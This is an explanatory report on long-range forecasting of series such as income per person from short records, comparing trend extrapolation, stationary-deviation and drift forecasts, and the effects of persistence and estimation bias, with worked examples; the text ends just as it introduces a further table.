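# Trend extrapolation and stationary models in long-range forecasting from short histories

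## What is being forecast, and what are the rival forecasts?

Long-range forecasting of a time series predicts a quantity's value decades ahead from its own past values. Economists forecast income per person this way, demographers forecast death rates, and engineers forecast the cost of a technology. The record is often short. A statistical office might have twenty years of reliable figures for income per person when a ministry wants to know the level fifty years ahead, a horizon two and a half times as long as the record. If income rose unevenly over those twenty years and the last year was a good one, the forecaster has to decide how much of the rise to carry forward and how much weight to give the good year.

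Climate policy needs long-range income forecasts because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide depends on how rich people will be while the gas is still in the air. Estimating that harm can mean projecting incomes for a century or more. For this reason, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, forecast income per person 50 and 100 years ahead in 113 countries. Their data went back to 1900 for some countries, but covered no more than 52 countries in any year before 1950. They left out every country with fewer than 50 years of data. The largest of these was Ukraine, which had 38 years. The median growth rate across their countries was 2.1% a year, enough to multiply income by about 12 over 118 years. Growth half a percentage point slower would have multiplied it by between six and seven, so a small error in the slope of a trend becomes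 a large error in the level of income.

Trends fitted to short records can mislead badly. In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) imagined a forecaster in 1960 who fits a straight line to US output per person in the 1950s and extends it to 1987, and another in 1970 who does the same with the 1960s. If the trend had been constant, the two forecasts would have roughly agreed. Instead, they were not close to each other or to the actual figure for 1987, and their margins of error were not a reliable guide to the range of possible outcomes. Stock and Watson called such forecasts "simple, intuitively appealing, and wrong". Either a lasting change in growth between the decades or random shocks that permanently moved the level of output could explain the failure, and the two forecasts alone are not enough to tell which.

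### Trend, deviation and stationarity

The history length, T, is the number of past observations the forecaster uses to fit a model. The horizon, h, is the number of periods between the last observation and the date of the forecast. With yearly data, the ministry's problem has T = 20 and h = 50.

Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of a growing series, because if the series grows at a constant percentage rate, its logarithm follows a straight line, which is easy to fit. A rise of 0.03 a year in the natural logarithm means growth of about 3% a year. In this report, y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the logarithms of the observed values.

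A *deterministic trend* is a fixed function of time around which the series moves, here the line a + bt, with intercept a and slope b. The *deviation* at date t is the gap between the series and that line:

d_t = y_t − (a + bt)

A series is *stationary* if its mean, its variance and its pattern of correlation over time do not change. Pollock says more simply in *Trends in Economic Time Series*, a lecture on separating trends from fluctuations, that any run of consecutive values looks much like any other run of the same length, whenever it begins. Income per person is non-stationary, since its average in one decade is well above its average in the decade before. A forecaster who wants to use the mathematics of stationary series therefore has to extract a stationary series from it.

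The two obvious candidates for a stationary quantity are the deviation from a fixed line, d_t, and the yearly change, y_t − y_{t−1}. If the deviations are stationary, statisticians call the series *trend-stationary*. If the level does not return to a fixed line but its changes are stationary, the series is *difference-stationary*. The simplest example of the second type is a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals last year's value plus a constant and a new random shock.

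The two descriptions can fit the same twenty points about equally well, but they differ in what happens after a shock. Suppose a recession cuts income by 5%. In a trend-stationary series, income later grows faster than usual until it returns to the old trend line. In a difference-stationary series, growth resumes at its usual rate from the lower level, so the loss is permanent. Pollock remarks that in some series an apparent trend may be only the accumulated effect of the fluctuations. Stock and Watson point out that one economist's "trend" can be another's "cycle" until the terms are defined, so the words alone do not help much here.

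### The forecast with the smallest mean squared error

To rank forecasts one needs a measure of how bad a miss is. The usual choice is the mean squared forecast error, the average of the squared gap between forecast and outcome. By that measure there is always a best forecast, the *conditional expectation*, which is the average of the future value given everything observed so far. Pollock, in *Forecasting with ARMA Models*, a later lecture in the same course, proves it, and the argument takes two lines. Let y be the future value, x the observations to date, m the conditional expectation of y given x, and g any other forecast that someone could compute from x. Then

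E(y − g)² = E(y − m)² + 2E[(y − m)(m − g)] + E(m − g)²

Given x, m − g is fixed and y − m averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term cannot be negative, so g cannot do better than m.

The last term, the average squared distance between g and the best forecast, is exactly how much the mean squared error of g exceeds that of the best forecast. The proof also implies that the errors of the best forecast are uncorrelated with the observations used to make it. If they were correlated, the forecaster could predict part of the error and remove it.

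The theorem concerns squared errors, measured here in logarithms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, converting the best forecast of a logarithm back into dollars gives the median of future income rather than its mean. More important, a forecaster can compute a conditional expectation only after stating how the future of the series depends on its past. The theorem therefore cannot be used to choose between a trend-stationary and a difference-stationary description.

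### Three formulas

People use the phrase "extrapolating the trend" for at least three different calculations, which can give very different answers.

The *trend-line forecast* is the fitted line carried forward, with the future deviation set to zero:

a + b(T + h)

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) derives the extended trend line as the conditional expectation for a series whose deviations from trend are independent from one period to the next. In such a series, today's deviation does not help predict later values. Many people who extend a trend line leave the deviation out without having any view about independence.

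The *stationary-deviation forecast* keeps the part of today's deviation that the forecaster expects to remain. Suppose that each deviation equals a share ρ of the previous one plus a new shock that nobody can predict:

d_t = ρd_{t−1} + ε_t

The share ρ is the *persistence* of the deviations, and for growth data it normally lies between zero and one. The expected deviation next year is ρd_T. The year after it is ρ times that, or ρ²d_T, and after h years it is ρ^h d_T. The forecast is therefore

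a + b(T + h) + ρ^h d_T

With ρ = 0.8, a deviation of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 after one year, 0.064 after two, and about 0.011 after ten.

The *drift forecast* does without a fitted line. It is the last observation plus the average past change for each period ahead:

y_T + h(y_T − y₁)/(T − 1)

The fraction is the average of the T − 1 yearly changes. In their sum, every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the last value minus the first. The method is therefore equivalent to drawing a line between the first and last observations and extending it into the future, as *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of a forecasting textbook, describes it.

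The drift forecast and the stationary-deviation forecast both depend on stationarity, but in different quantities. The stationary-deviation forecast assumes that deviations from a fixed line are stationary, while the drift forecast assumes that changes are, because the average past change is a sensible guide to future changes only if their mean stays constant. Classifying the drift forecast as trend extrapolation and the stationary-deviation forecast as stationary modelling would therefore be a mistake if it implied that only the latter depends on stationarity.

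The formulas are also closely related. Setting ρ = 0 in the stationary-deviation forecast gives the trend-line forecast. Setting ρ = 1, the case called a *unit root*, means that no part of a deviation dies out, and the formula becomes a + b(T + h) + d_T, which equals y_T + bh, the last value plus the slope for each year ahead. Pollock uses this limit to show how a model with a global straight-line trend turns into a random walk with drift. Another section of the textbook, *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, shows that the two models share one regression equation and differ only in whether the error term must be differenced once to make it stationary, yet they forecast quite differently. Economists have long argued over which model suits their data, and a standard reference is Nelson and Plosser (1982), *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*. The choice hardly matters for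 some purposes, but it does matter for a forecast of the level, as *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* argues, because the two models have different long-run dynamics.

The drift forecast, the simplest of its family, is the right conditional expectation, apart from error in the estimated slope, when yearly changes are uncorrelated. If an unusually large change tends to be followed by another, a better forecast adds something for the latest change. Let φ be the share of an unusual change that carries over to the next year. The forecast then adds φ times the excess of the last change over the average in the first year, φ² times it in the second, and so on, for a total of φ/(1 − φ) times the excess. Stock and Watson report that Guy Orcutt, in 1948, using annual American data from 1919 to 1932, found a value of about 0.3 for many series. With φ at 0.3, a year in which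 growth was 0.02 above average would raise the long-range forecast by a further 0.009 or so. This correction levels off quickly, while the slope adds to the forecast every year.

### A twenty-year example

The table compares the forecasts for an example with 20 yearly values of income per person, in logarithms, and a trend line that rises by 0.03 a year. The first value lies exactly on the line and the last lies 0.10 above it, so income in the latest year was about 10% above the trend. Persistence is 0.8. The line and the persistence are assumed to be known, although a real forecaster would have to estimate both from the same 20 values. Each forecast is measured from today's point on the line, not from today's actual value.

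| Horizon | Trend-line forecast | Stationary-deviation forecast | Drift forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.135 |
| h = 5 | 0.150 | 0.183 | 0.276 |
| h = 20 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.805 |

Today's value is 0.100 on this scale. The trend-line forecast for next year is 0.030, a fall in income of about 7%, with the whole deviation disappearing within the year. Few people would forecast that for a national economy after one good year. The stationary-deviation forecast is a rise of about 1%, because trend growth is slightly larger than the decline in the deviation, and the drift forecast is a rise of about 3.5%. At this horizon, the stationary-deviation forecast is much closer to the drift forecast than to the trend-line forecast.

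Twenty years out, the stationary-deviation forecast has moved to within 0.001 of the trend-line forecast, because ρ^h has shrunk to about 0.01, while the drift forecast is 0.2 higher than either. The log forecasts of 0.600 (trend line), 0.601 (stationary deviation) and 0.805 (drift) correspond to growth by factors of 1.82, 1.82 and 2.24 from today's trend level. Measured from today's actual income, which is already above the trend line, the factors are 1.65, 1.65 and 2.02, so the first two forecasts imply that income will rise by about two thirds in twenty years, and the drift forecast implies that it will double.

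The drift forecast differs from the trend line in its starting point and its slope, and both differences come from the final year's deviation of 0.10. The drift forecast starts from the last observation, so it keeps the whole deviation at every horizon. Its slope is steeper because the series rose by 0.67 between the first and last observations, while the line rose by 19 × 0.03 = 0.57. Dividing 0.67 by 19 gives 0.0353 a year instead of 0.03. Clements and Hendry give the general rule that, when a series moves around a fixed line, its average change exceeds the slope of the line by the last deviation minus the first, divided by the number of changes. After twenty years, the higher starting point accounts for 0.100 of the gap between the two forecasts and the steeper slope for 0.105.

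Much depends on where the record happens to begin and end. Had the first value also been 0.10 above the line, the two deviations would have cancelled, the slope would have been exactly 0.03, and the gap would have stayed at 0.10 permanently. Had the first value been 0.10 below the line, the gap after twenty years would have been 0.31. The 18 values in between do not affect the forecast. This is not a defect if the series has a unit root, because the last observation then still contains every past shock and the average change is the natural estimate of the drift. If the deviations die out, the forecaster has mistaken a temporary high for permanent growth.

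A longer record reduces the final deviation's effect on the slope but not its effect on the starting point. With 100 yearly values instead of 20, the same deviation would add only 0.001 a year to the slope, or 0.02 over twenty years. With 20 values and the ministry's fifty-year horizon, the drift forecast ends 0.36 above the trend line, and income reaches 6.4 times today's trend level instead of 4.5 times.

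## Why rest a long-range forecast on the trend alone?

For the twenty-year record above, extending the trend line and modelling the deviations give forecasts within 0.001 of each other at a horizon of twenty years. The classical case for long-range trend extrapolation generalises from that near-agreement. It has three premises:

1. If the deviations are stationary, today's deviation is of less and less use for predicting later ones, and of almost no use for a distant date.
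2. A forecaster cannot build a good model of the deviations from a short record. Leaving them out loses little and avoids extra estimates.
3. Modelling the deviations hardly improves the fitted line.

If all three premises hold, the forecaster can fit a line by ordinary least squares, which picks the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of squared deviations, and extend the line into the future. The first two premises come from the habits of economists and business forecasters, and the third is a mathematical theorem from the 1950s.

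### From business cycles to long-range forecasts

The practice of splitting a series into a trend and other movements spread through economics after 1919, when the American economist Warren Persons published his method for analysing business conditions. Burns (1954), in *Frickey on the Decomposition of Time Series*, describes how Persons treated a series as a composite of a long-run trend, a seasonal pattern, a business cycle and an irregular remainder. Persons hoped to forecast the cycle, so he removed the trend and the seasons and studied what was left. In an example from *Interpretation of the Index of General Business Conditions*, analysts fitted a straight line to monthly interest rates on commercial paper from 1903 to 1916. The line sloped gently down, and they corrected the rates for it before looking for cycles.

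These economists therefore fitted the trend line in order to remove it, which is the opposite of using it for a long-range forecast. Wesley Mitchell, in *Business Cycles* (1927), remarked that trends had been computed mainly by people "concerned to get rid of them", and that little was known about the trends themselves.

Some of Mitchell's contemporaries thought the trend measured economic progress from one generation to the next. They saw this progress as more fundamental than the cycles, which were temporary changes in its pace. On that view, a forecast for the next generation is a forecast of the trend. In 1922, writing about how to forecast demand, Raymond Prescott proposed that industries pass through similar stages, from experiment to rapid growth, slowing growth and then stability. He thought one S-shaped curve, the Gompertz curve, described the growth of all of them. Simon Kuznets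 fitted many such curves and found that another S-shaped curve, the logistic, fit well more often. Mitchell was more cautious about projecting these curves, and wrote that a line with an excellent fit to one period commonly stops fitting when extended by a few years.

By the 1960s, trend lines had become a standard tool for long-range business forecasting. Granger (1967), in *Simple trend fitting for long‐range forecasting*, listed causal models and regressions on leading variables among the available methods, but thought trend fitting was generally worth considering too. The advice was to keep the curve simple. *The Perils of Polynomials*, published in 1963, warned that the statistical error of a polynomial trend is very large at the ends of the record and grows alarmingly beyond them. Chambers and Mullick (1976), in *Forecasting for planning*, reported that many planners avoided trend forecasts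 because they aimed to depart from past trends, which made history seem of little value. This objection applies to extrapolation in general, so it gives no reason to prefer a model of the deviations from the trend.

According to Inder and Snyder (1997), in *Trend stability and structural change*, economists based the stationary-deviation model on the view that business cycles are too irregular for a fixed formula and that predicting their effects in the medium to long term is overambitious. At a long enough horizon, the same reasoning justifies dropping the deviation altogether and forecasting from the trend alone.

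### How quickly today's deviation fades

The rule d_t = ρd_{t−1} + ε_t, applied h times, gives

d_{T+h} = ρ^h d_T + (ε_{T+h} + ρε_{T+h−1} + … + ρ^{h−1}ε_{T+1})

The forecaster knows the first term and cannot predict anything in the bracket. The deviations are stationary, so their variance v is the same at every date. The first term and the bracket are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to v. The first term has variance ρ^(2h)v, which leaves (1 − ρ^(2h))v for the bracket.

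If the trend line is known, a forecast from the line alone misses by the whole future deviation, so its mean squared error is the deviation's variance, v. The stationary-deviation forecast also uses today's deviation, so it misses only by the part of the future deviation that today's doesn't predict. This reduces the mean squared error by a share ρ^(2h), to v(1 − ρ^(2h)).

| Horizon in years | Share removed, ρ = 0.8 | Share removed, ρ = 0.95 |
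|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 11% | 60% |
| 10 | 1% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.6% |

A convenient summary is the half-life, the time it takes for half of a deviation to disappear. Setting ρ^h equal to one half gives

half-life = ln(0.5)/ln(ρ)

The half-life is 3.1 years for ρ = 0.8 and 13.5 years for ρ = 0.95. The share of variance removed depends on ρ^(2h), so its half-life is half as long.

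Whether a horizon counts as long depends on the half-life of deviations from the trend. In the example, income is 0.10 above its trend. After fifty years, the expected deviation is about a millionth with ρ = 0.8 and 0.008 with ρ = 0.95, both small compared with fifty years of growth. After ten years with ρ = 0.95, however, the expected deviation is still 0.06, and a forecaster who ignores it will on average underestimate income by about 6%.

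The shares in the table are averages over many starting dates. For a forecast made from a particular date, ignoring the deviation from trend adds ρ^(2h)d_T² to the expected squared error, so doubling the deviation quadruples the added error. A forecaster who starts from the bottom of a depression therefore has more reason to take the deviation into account than one who starts from an ordinary year.

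Stationarity alone does not guarantee that today's deviation from the trend becomes less useful as the forecast range grows. A perfectly regular nine-year cycle with a random starting point is stationary, but anyone who has observed the cycle can predict it forever. Some of the investigators Mitchell surveyed were searching for periodic cycles of this kind. If they had found them, today's position in the cycle would have been useful for forecasting at any range. The classical argument requires deviations that are irregular as well as stationary, and the rule above ensures this by adding an unpredictable shock every year.

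Inder and Snyder measured the fading on real data. They took 51 non-seasonal series from the M1 competition, in which Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on the same data in 1982. They forecast each series twice, once from a straight line alone and once from a line plus a persistent deviation. Modelling the deviation reduced the median error from 8.5% to 3.3% one period ahead, from 17.5% to 11.0% six periods ahead and from 14.2% to 7.7% twelve periods ahead. At fifteen periods the gain was only about one percentage point, and at eighteen the line alone did slightly better, with a median error of 19.8% against 21.2%.

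The gain disappears roughly as the formula implies, but a period was a year for 20 of the series, a quarter for 14 and a month for 17. Only the monthly forecasts went beyond eight periods, so the gain vanished a year and a half ahead. The yearly forecasts stopped at six years. The test is good evidence against ignoring deviations over short horizons, but it cannot show what happens over fifty years.

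### The cost of one more estimate

A trend-line forecast needs two estimates, the intercept and the slope. The stationary-deviation forecast also needs the persistence of deviations and today's deviation, and the forecaster can measure that deviation only from the fitted line. Rosenblatt noted in *Some Regression Problems in Time Series Analysis* (1956) that the correlations among deviations are usually unknown and that estimating them precisely enough takes a reasonably large sample.

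Simulations with short records support his caution. Park and Mitchell (1978), in *Estimating the autocorrelated error model with trended data*, compared seven ways of fitting a regression with a trending explanatory variable in samples of 20 and 50 observations. In their 1979 sequel, all the methods that estimated the persistence from the data seriously understated the standard errors, so the estimates would have seemed much more precise than they were.

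That does not make leaving the deviation out a neutral choice. It amounts to setting ρ to zero, so the fair comparison is between zero and a rough guess. If the true persistence is ρ and the forecaster uses r, the extra expected squared error is (r^h − ρ^h)²d_T². With the deviation left out, it is ρ^(2h)d_T². A positive guess is therefore better than zero whenever

r < 2^(1/h) ρ

If the true persistence is 0.8, any guess between zero and one gives a better one-year forecast than leaving the deviation out. At five years the guess has to be below 0.92, and at twenty years it has to be below 0.83. A forecaster can therefore be very wrong about persistence at a short horizon, where the deviation matters most, and still improve the forecast, but at a long horizon an overestimate can be worse than leaving the deviation out. For example, with a deviation of 0.10, a forecaster who uses 0.95 will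 add 0.036 to a twenty-year forecast when the right addition is 0.001.

Leaving the deviation out is about as large a mistake if the true ρ is 0.95, since a twenty-year forecast then omits the same 0.036. The case for using the trend alone is therefore strong when the horizon is many of the deviation's half-lives long and weak when it is only one or two. Slow-fading deviations are also the hardest to study in a short record, since a twenty-year history covers only one and a half half-lives when ρ is 0.95.

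### Does the fitted line suffer?

Even if today's deviation has no bearing on the distant future, modelling the deviations might still give a better estimate of the slope. Ordinary least squares fits the line as if the deviations were unrelated. When they persist, neighbouring observations partly repeat the same information, and a method that allows for this should do better.

*Generalised least squares* is that method. If ρ is known, the forecaster subtracts ρ times the previous value from each observation:

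y_t − ρy_{t−1} = a(1 − ρ) + b[t − ρ(t − 1)] + ε_t

The errors in this equation are the yearly shocks, which are uncorrelated, so the forecaster can estimate a and b by ordinary least squares. The first observation has no predecessor, so the forecaster keeps it by multiplying it by √(1 − ρ²), which gives its error the same variance as the others. The resulting estimates have the smallest variance of any unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the observations.

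Ulf Grenander and Murray Rosenblatt proved that ordinary least squares is *asymptotically efficient* for a polynomial trend with stationary deviations. As the record grows, the ratio of its variance to that of generalised least squares tends to one, even though ordinary least squares ignores the correlations among the deviations.

The proof uses the spectrum of the deviations, which describes how their variance divides between slow and fast movements. In a long record, a polynomial trend behaves like an infinitely slow movement, with a frequency of zero. Rosenblatt showed that the limiting variance under ordinary least squares depends on the average of the spectrum over the frequencies in the trend. Under generalised least squares, it depends on the reciprocal of the average of one over the spectrum. These two quantities usually differ, but when the trend has only one frequency, both equal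 the spectrum at that frequency. For a straight line with deviations of persistence ρ, both slope variances approach

12σ² / [(1 − ρ)²T³]

where σ² is the variance of the yearly shock.

The result requires several conditions:

- The deviations are stationary, and their spectrum is continuous and positive at every frequency.
- The sum of squares of each trend term grows without limit, but a few additional observations make almost no proportional difference to it in a long record.
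- The trend terms do not become indistinguishable from one another as the record grows.

The condition on additional observations excludes an exponential trend, because the latest few values always make up a large part of its sum of squares, but the theorem does apply to a straight line fitted to logarithms. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Uematsu (2016), in *Asymptotic efficiency of the OLS estimator with singular limiting sample moment matrices*, constructed a model in which ordinary least squares is efficient although one of the conditions fails.

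A theorem about ever longer records may not be a good guide to a ministry's twenty observations, so Rosenblatt also calculated the variances for short records. The table shows how much generalised least squares reduces the variance of the slope in his calculations when the true persistence is known.

| Persistence | Reduction with 20 observations | Reduction with 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
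| 0.4 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.8 | 16.3% | 13.3% |

With 20 observations and ρ = 0.8, the variance falls by about a sixth and the standard error by about 9%, which is a useful but modest improvement. Lee and Lund (2012), in *A Refined Efficiency Rate for Ordinary Least Squares and Generalized Least Squares*, later proved that the variances of the two methods converge faster than statisticians had thought. The difference between the variances shrinks faster than the variances themselves by one power of T, so the percentage reduction eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. With ρ = 0.8, Rosenblatt's figures have hardly begun to fall at that rate by 50 observations. His limiting formula is also inaccurate for short records, giving more than twice the true slope variance for 20 observations at the same ρ.

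The last section's example, in which the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a persistence of 0.8, puts these percentages in proportion. By Rosenblatt's figures, the standard error of the slope is 0.0039 a year with ordinary least squares and 0.0036 with generalised least squares. A date fifty years ahead is 59.5 years from the middle of the record, so the slope error contributes a typical miss of 0.23 with ordinary least squares and 0.21 with generalised. The future deviation contributes only 0.05. With either method, the typical error is more than a fifth of income, and nearly all of it comes from having only twenty observations of a persistent series.

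The premise is roughly right that a forecaster can fit the line without modelling the deviations. But even if the fit is efficient, the forecaster needs to consider the deviations to judge its accuracy. The usual formula for the standard error treats them as unrelated, and here it would give 0.0019 instead of 0.0039.

The theorem is also a poor guide when persistence is close to one. Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, compared several estimators in that range and found that the choice between them matters. They generally preferred the Prais–Winsten method, a version of generalised least squares that estimates ρ and keeps the first observation. They used their results to estimate growth rates of income per person in 128 countries.

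### What the argument takes for granted

These arguments assume that deviations from the trend are stationary. The fading formula uses a fixed variance and a persistence below one, and the Grenander–Rosenblatt result needs a finite spectrum at frequency zero. If the series has a unit root, shocks never fade and the argument for using the trend alone fails. Franses and Kleibergen (1996), in *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data*, note that trend terms dominate long-run forecasts from both trend-stationary and difference-stationary models, but in their tests on American data the trend-stationary forecasts were often worse than the difference-stationary ones.

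The argument also assumes that the forecaster knows the shape of the trend. Grenander and Rosenblatt compared two ways of estimating the coefficients of a given curve, but neither corrects for choosing the wrong curve. In *Extrapolation*, a guide for forecasters, Armstrong advises using pure extrapolation when, among other things, the situation is stable, which a short record can hardly establish.

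These assumptions are connected, because the deviations depend on which trend the forecaster chooses. Burns recounts how the economist Edwin Frickey collected 23 trends that other investigators had fitted to pig-iron production and measured the cycles around each. The average cycle lasted three or four years around some trends and 40 to 45 years around others. A forecaster can therefore make the deviations fade faster by choosing a more flexible trend. But flexible curves extrapolate badly. Pollock shows that raising the degree of a polynomial by one can reverse the direction of one of its ends, even when the new curve fits the past more closely.

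## What does modelling the deviations add, and how much data does it need?

The rule that a share ρ of each deviation carries over to the next year is the simplest case of a general theory. In the late 1930s and the 1940s, mathematicians worked out the best linear forecast of any stationary series, where "linear" means a weighted sum of past values. The theory assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the deviations are correlated over time, but with twenty observations, estimating that correlation is the main difficulty.

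### From Wold's decomposition to a usable forecast

In 1938 the Swedish statistician Herman Wold proved that every stationary series is the sum of two parts. One part is perfectly predictable from its own past, like the regular nine-year cycle mentioned earlier. The other is a weighted sum of present and past shocks:

d_t = ε_t + ψ₁ε_{t−1} + ψ₂ε_{t−2} + …

The shocks are uncorrelated and have the same variance, σ². Economists rarely expect a perfectly regular cycle in their data, so they normally keep only the weighted sum of shocks. If a share ρ of each year's deviation carries over to the next, the weight on a shock from j years ago is ρ^j.

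Andrei Kolmogorov in the Soviet Union and Norbert Wiener in the United States independently solved the prediction problem a few years later. The deviation h years ahead is a weighted sum of shocks that have already happened and shocks still to come. Nobody can predict the future shocks, so the forecaster sets them to zero and keeps the rest:

ψ_h ε_T + ψ_{h+1} ε_{T−1} + ψ_{h+2} ε_{T−2} + …

The mean squared error of this forecast comes only from the future shocks and equals

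σ²(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ_{h−1}²)

Pollock shows that any other weights would increase this error. As with the simple rule, the advantage over forecasting a deviation of zero fades at longer horizons, and the weights determine how fast. Wold's shocks are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so a non-linear forecast might do better. If the series is normally distributed, though, the linear forecast is the conditional expectation.

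The formula needs infinitely many weights, and no record is long enough to estimate them one by one. *Autoregressive moving-average* models generate all of them from a few numbers, by making each deviation depend on a few earlier deviations and a few earlier shocks. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins made these models a standard tool with a textbook published in 1970. With one term of each kind, the model is

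d_t = ρd_{t−1} + ε_t − θε_{t−1}

and the forecast for h years ahead is

ρ^{h−1}(ρ − θ)(d_T + θd_{T−1} + θ²d_{T−2} + …)

A persistent deviation that statisticians measure with some error follows this model. With ρ = 0.8 and θ = 0.3, next year's forecast weights this year's deviation by 0.5, last year's by 0.15 and the one before by 0.045. If income is 0.10 above trend this year after many years exactly on it, the forecast for next year is 0.05 above trend. This is lower than the 0.08 that the simpler rule gives because part of the jump is probably measurement error. If income has been 0.10 above trend for many years, the forecast is 0.071 above trend.

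### The procedure

In practice a forecaster works through five steps:

1. Fit the trend by least squares and subtract it from the data. The residuals are estimates of the deviations.
2. Calculate the correlation between each residual and the one before it, then the one two years before, and so on. If the deviations were unrelated, each of these correlations would lie between about −2/√T and 2/√T in 95% of samples.
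3. If the correlations are larger than that, regress each residual on the previous one or two.
4. Use the regression to forecast next year's deviation, put that forecast back into the regression to get the year after, and repeat up to the horizon.
5. Add the trend back.

With 20 observations the limits in the second step are about ±0.45, so a forecaster can easily miss a persistence of 0.4.

Suppose the third step gives d_t = 1.3d_{t−1} − 0.4d_{t−2} + ε_t, and the last two residuals are 0.05 and 0.10. The forecast for next year is 1.3 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.110. For the year after it is 1.3 × 0.110 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.103, and the next two forecasts are 0.090 and 0.076. The boom grows a little before it fades, which a model with a single persistence parameter cannot reproduce. Solving the recursion gives 0.20 × 0.8^h − 0.10 × 0.5^h for the forecast h years ahead, and the 0.8^h term soon dominates.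 After twenty years the expected deviation is 0.002, compared with 0.001 under the simple rule with ρ = 0.8, so the second lag matters for the next few years but hardly at all for a distant date.

A forecaster can also merge the first and third steps into one regression of each value on a constant, the date and the previous value:

y_t = α + βt + ρy_{t−1} + ε_t

The slope of the trend is then β/(1 − ρ). *Mean estimation bias in least squares estimation of autoregressive processes* proves that the average difference between the persistence estimates from the one-step and two-step methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T². The two estimates therefore have nearly the same bias in a record of moderate length.

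### How much twenty observations are worth

When deviations persist, each observation partly repeats the one before. The average of T independent values with variance v has variance v/T. If the values have persistence ρ, the variance is instead

(v/T)[1 + 2(1 − 1/T)ρ + 2(1 − 2/T)ρ² + …]

and in a long record the bracket approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The T observations therefore carry about as much information on the mean as

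T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With T = 20 and ρ = 0.8, that is 2.2. The exact sum for so short a record gives 2.8, which is hardly more comfortable. To know the mean as well as twenty independent observations would reveal it, the forecaster would need about 180 years of data.

More frequent measurement does not help. Twenty years of monthly figures give 240 observations, but a yearly persistence of 0.8 corresponds to a monthly persistence of 0.982, and the formula again gives 2.2. The amount of information depends on how many times the series could have left its mean and returned, and so on the number of years.

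Persistence increases the variance of an estimated trend slope somewhat less than that of an estimated mean. With 20 observations and ρ = 0.8, it multiplies the variance of the least-squares slope by about four, compared with seven for the mean.

### Why deviations look shorter-lived than they are

The estimate of persistence is imprecise and, on average, too low. This is partly because the fitted line follows the slow swings in the data as well as the trend. Suppose the last of 20 values lies 0.10 above the true trend and ρ is 0.8. On average, the least-squares line rises and tilts so far towards the recent values that the last residual is only about 0.035, compared with 0.081 if the deviations were independent. The residuals also cross zero more often than the true deviations do, so they seem to fade faster.

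Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR* *Models*, derived the approximate size of the bias. Regressing a series on its own previous value, without a constant, gives an average error of −2ρ/T. Estimating a constant adds −(1 + ρ)/T, and estimating a straight-line trend adds the same amount again. The total is

−(2 + 4ρ)/T

A quadratic trend would add a further −(1 + ρ)/T, even if the true trend were straight.

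For a true persistence of 0.9 and 20 observations, the formula gives a bias of −0.28, so the average estimate is 0.62. Van Giersbergen warns that such formulas can be substantially wrong when persistence is close to one, and simulations show that the actual bias is larger. Tanizaki (2000), in *Bias correction of OLSE in the regression model with lagged dependent variables*, generated 10,000 artificial series for each of several record lengths and fitted a trend and a persistence to each series. Falk and Roy (2006), in *Efficiency Tradeoffs in Estimating the Linear Trend Plus Noise Model*, did the same with 100 observations. The table compares their average estimates with the formula's for a true persistence of 0.9.

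| Observations | Average estimate by the formula | Average estimate in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.620 | 0.534 |
| 40 | 0.760 | 0.716 |
| 60 | 0.807 | 0.785 |
| 100 | 0.844 | 0.834 |

An estimate of 0.534 implies that a deviation has a half-life of 1.1 years, when the true half-life is 6.6 years. If income is 0.10 above trend, the right forecast for five years ahead is 0.059 above trend, but the forecaster predicts only 0.004 above. This is nearly the same as a trend-line forecast, even though the forecaster has modelled the deviations.

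The estimates also vary widely between samples. In Tanizaki's simulations with 20 observations, their standard deviation was about 0.23. The average estimate was 0.343 when the true persistence was 0.6, and only 0.19 higher when it was 0.9. A forecaster with one short record can therefore barely distinguish deviations that halve in a year and a half from deviations that take more than six years to halve.

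### Correcting the persistence and improving the trend

Because the size of the bias depends on the true persistence, Tanizaki corrected for it by simulating the model with different values of ρ until the average least-squares estimate matched the one from the data. This method corrects an estimate of 0.5 from 20 observations with a fitted trend to 0.85. When the true value was 0.9, the corrected estimates averaged 0.81 instead of 0.53, and the root mean squared error fell from 0.43 to 0.30. When the true value was 0.6, the error fell only from 0.35 to 0.33, because removing the bias made the estimates more scattered.

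The bias matters for real data too. Andrews and Chen (1994) applied a similar correction to an extended version of the American series that Nelson and Plosser had studied. The ordinary least squares estimates had indicated that all fourteen series return to a trend, but after the correction, the estimates for eight of them indicated a unit root.

Another remedy is to improve the trend line itself. In *Forecasting autoregressive time series in the presence of deterministic components*, Ng and Vogelsang (2002) studied forecasts of strongly persistent series. They found that removing an ordinary least-squares trend first and then estimating the persistence gives much less precise forecasts than estimating both in one regression. Even in large samples, the distribution of the two-step forecast errors has two peaks. Fitting the trend by generalised least squares, with an estimated persistence,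 tended to give more accurate forecasts than fitting it by ordinary least squares. For highly persistent series, they found that errors could fall sharply when the forecaster also ran a preliminary test for a unit root.

Generalised least squares helps because it adapts the fitted line to how persistent the deviations are. When ρ = 0, it gives the ordinary least-squares line. As ρ approaches one, the line's slope approaches the average yearly change that the drift forecast uses.

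The table illustrates the gains with the root mean squared forecast error for the running example, as an approximate percentage of income. The example has 20 observations, and its deviations have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a persistence of 0.8. The value 0.54 is the average estimate of persistence that the bias formula implies when the true value is 0.8.

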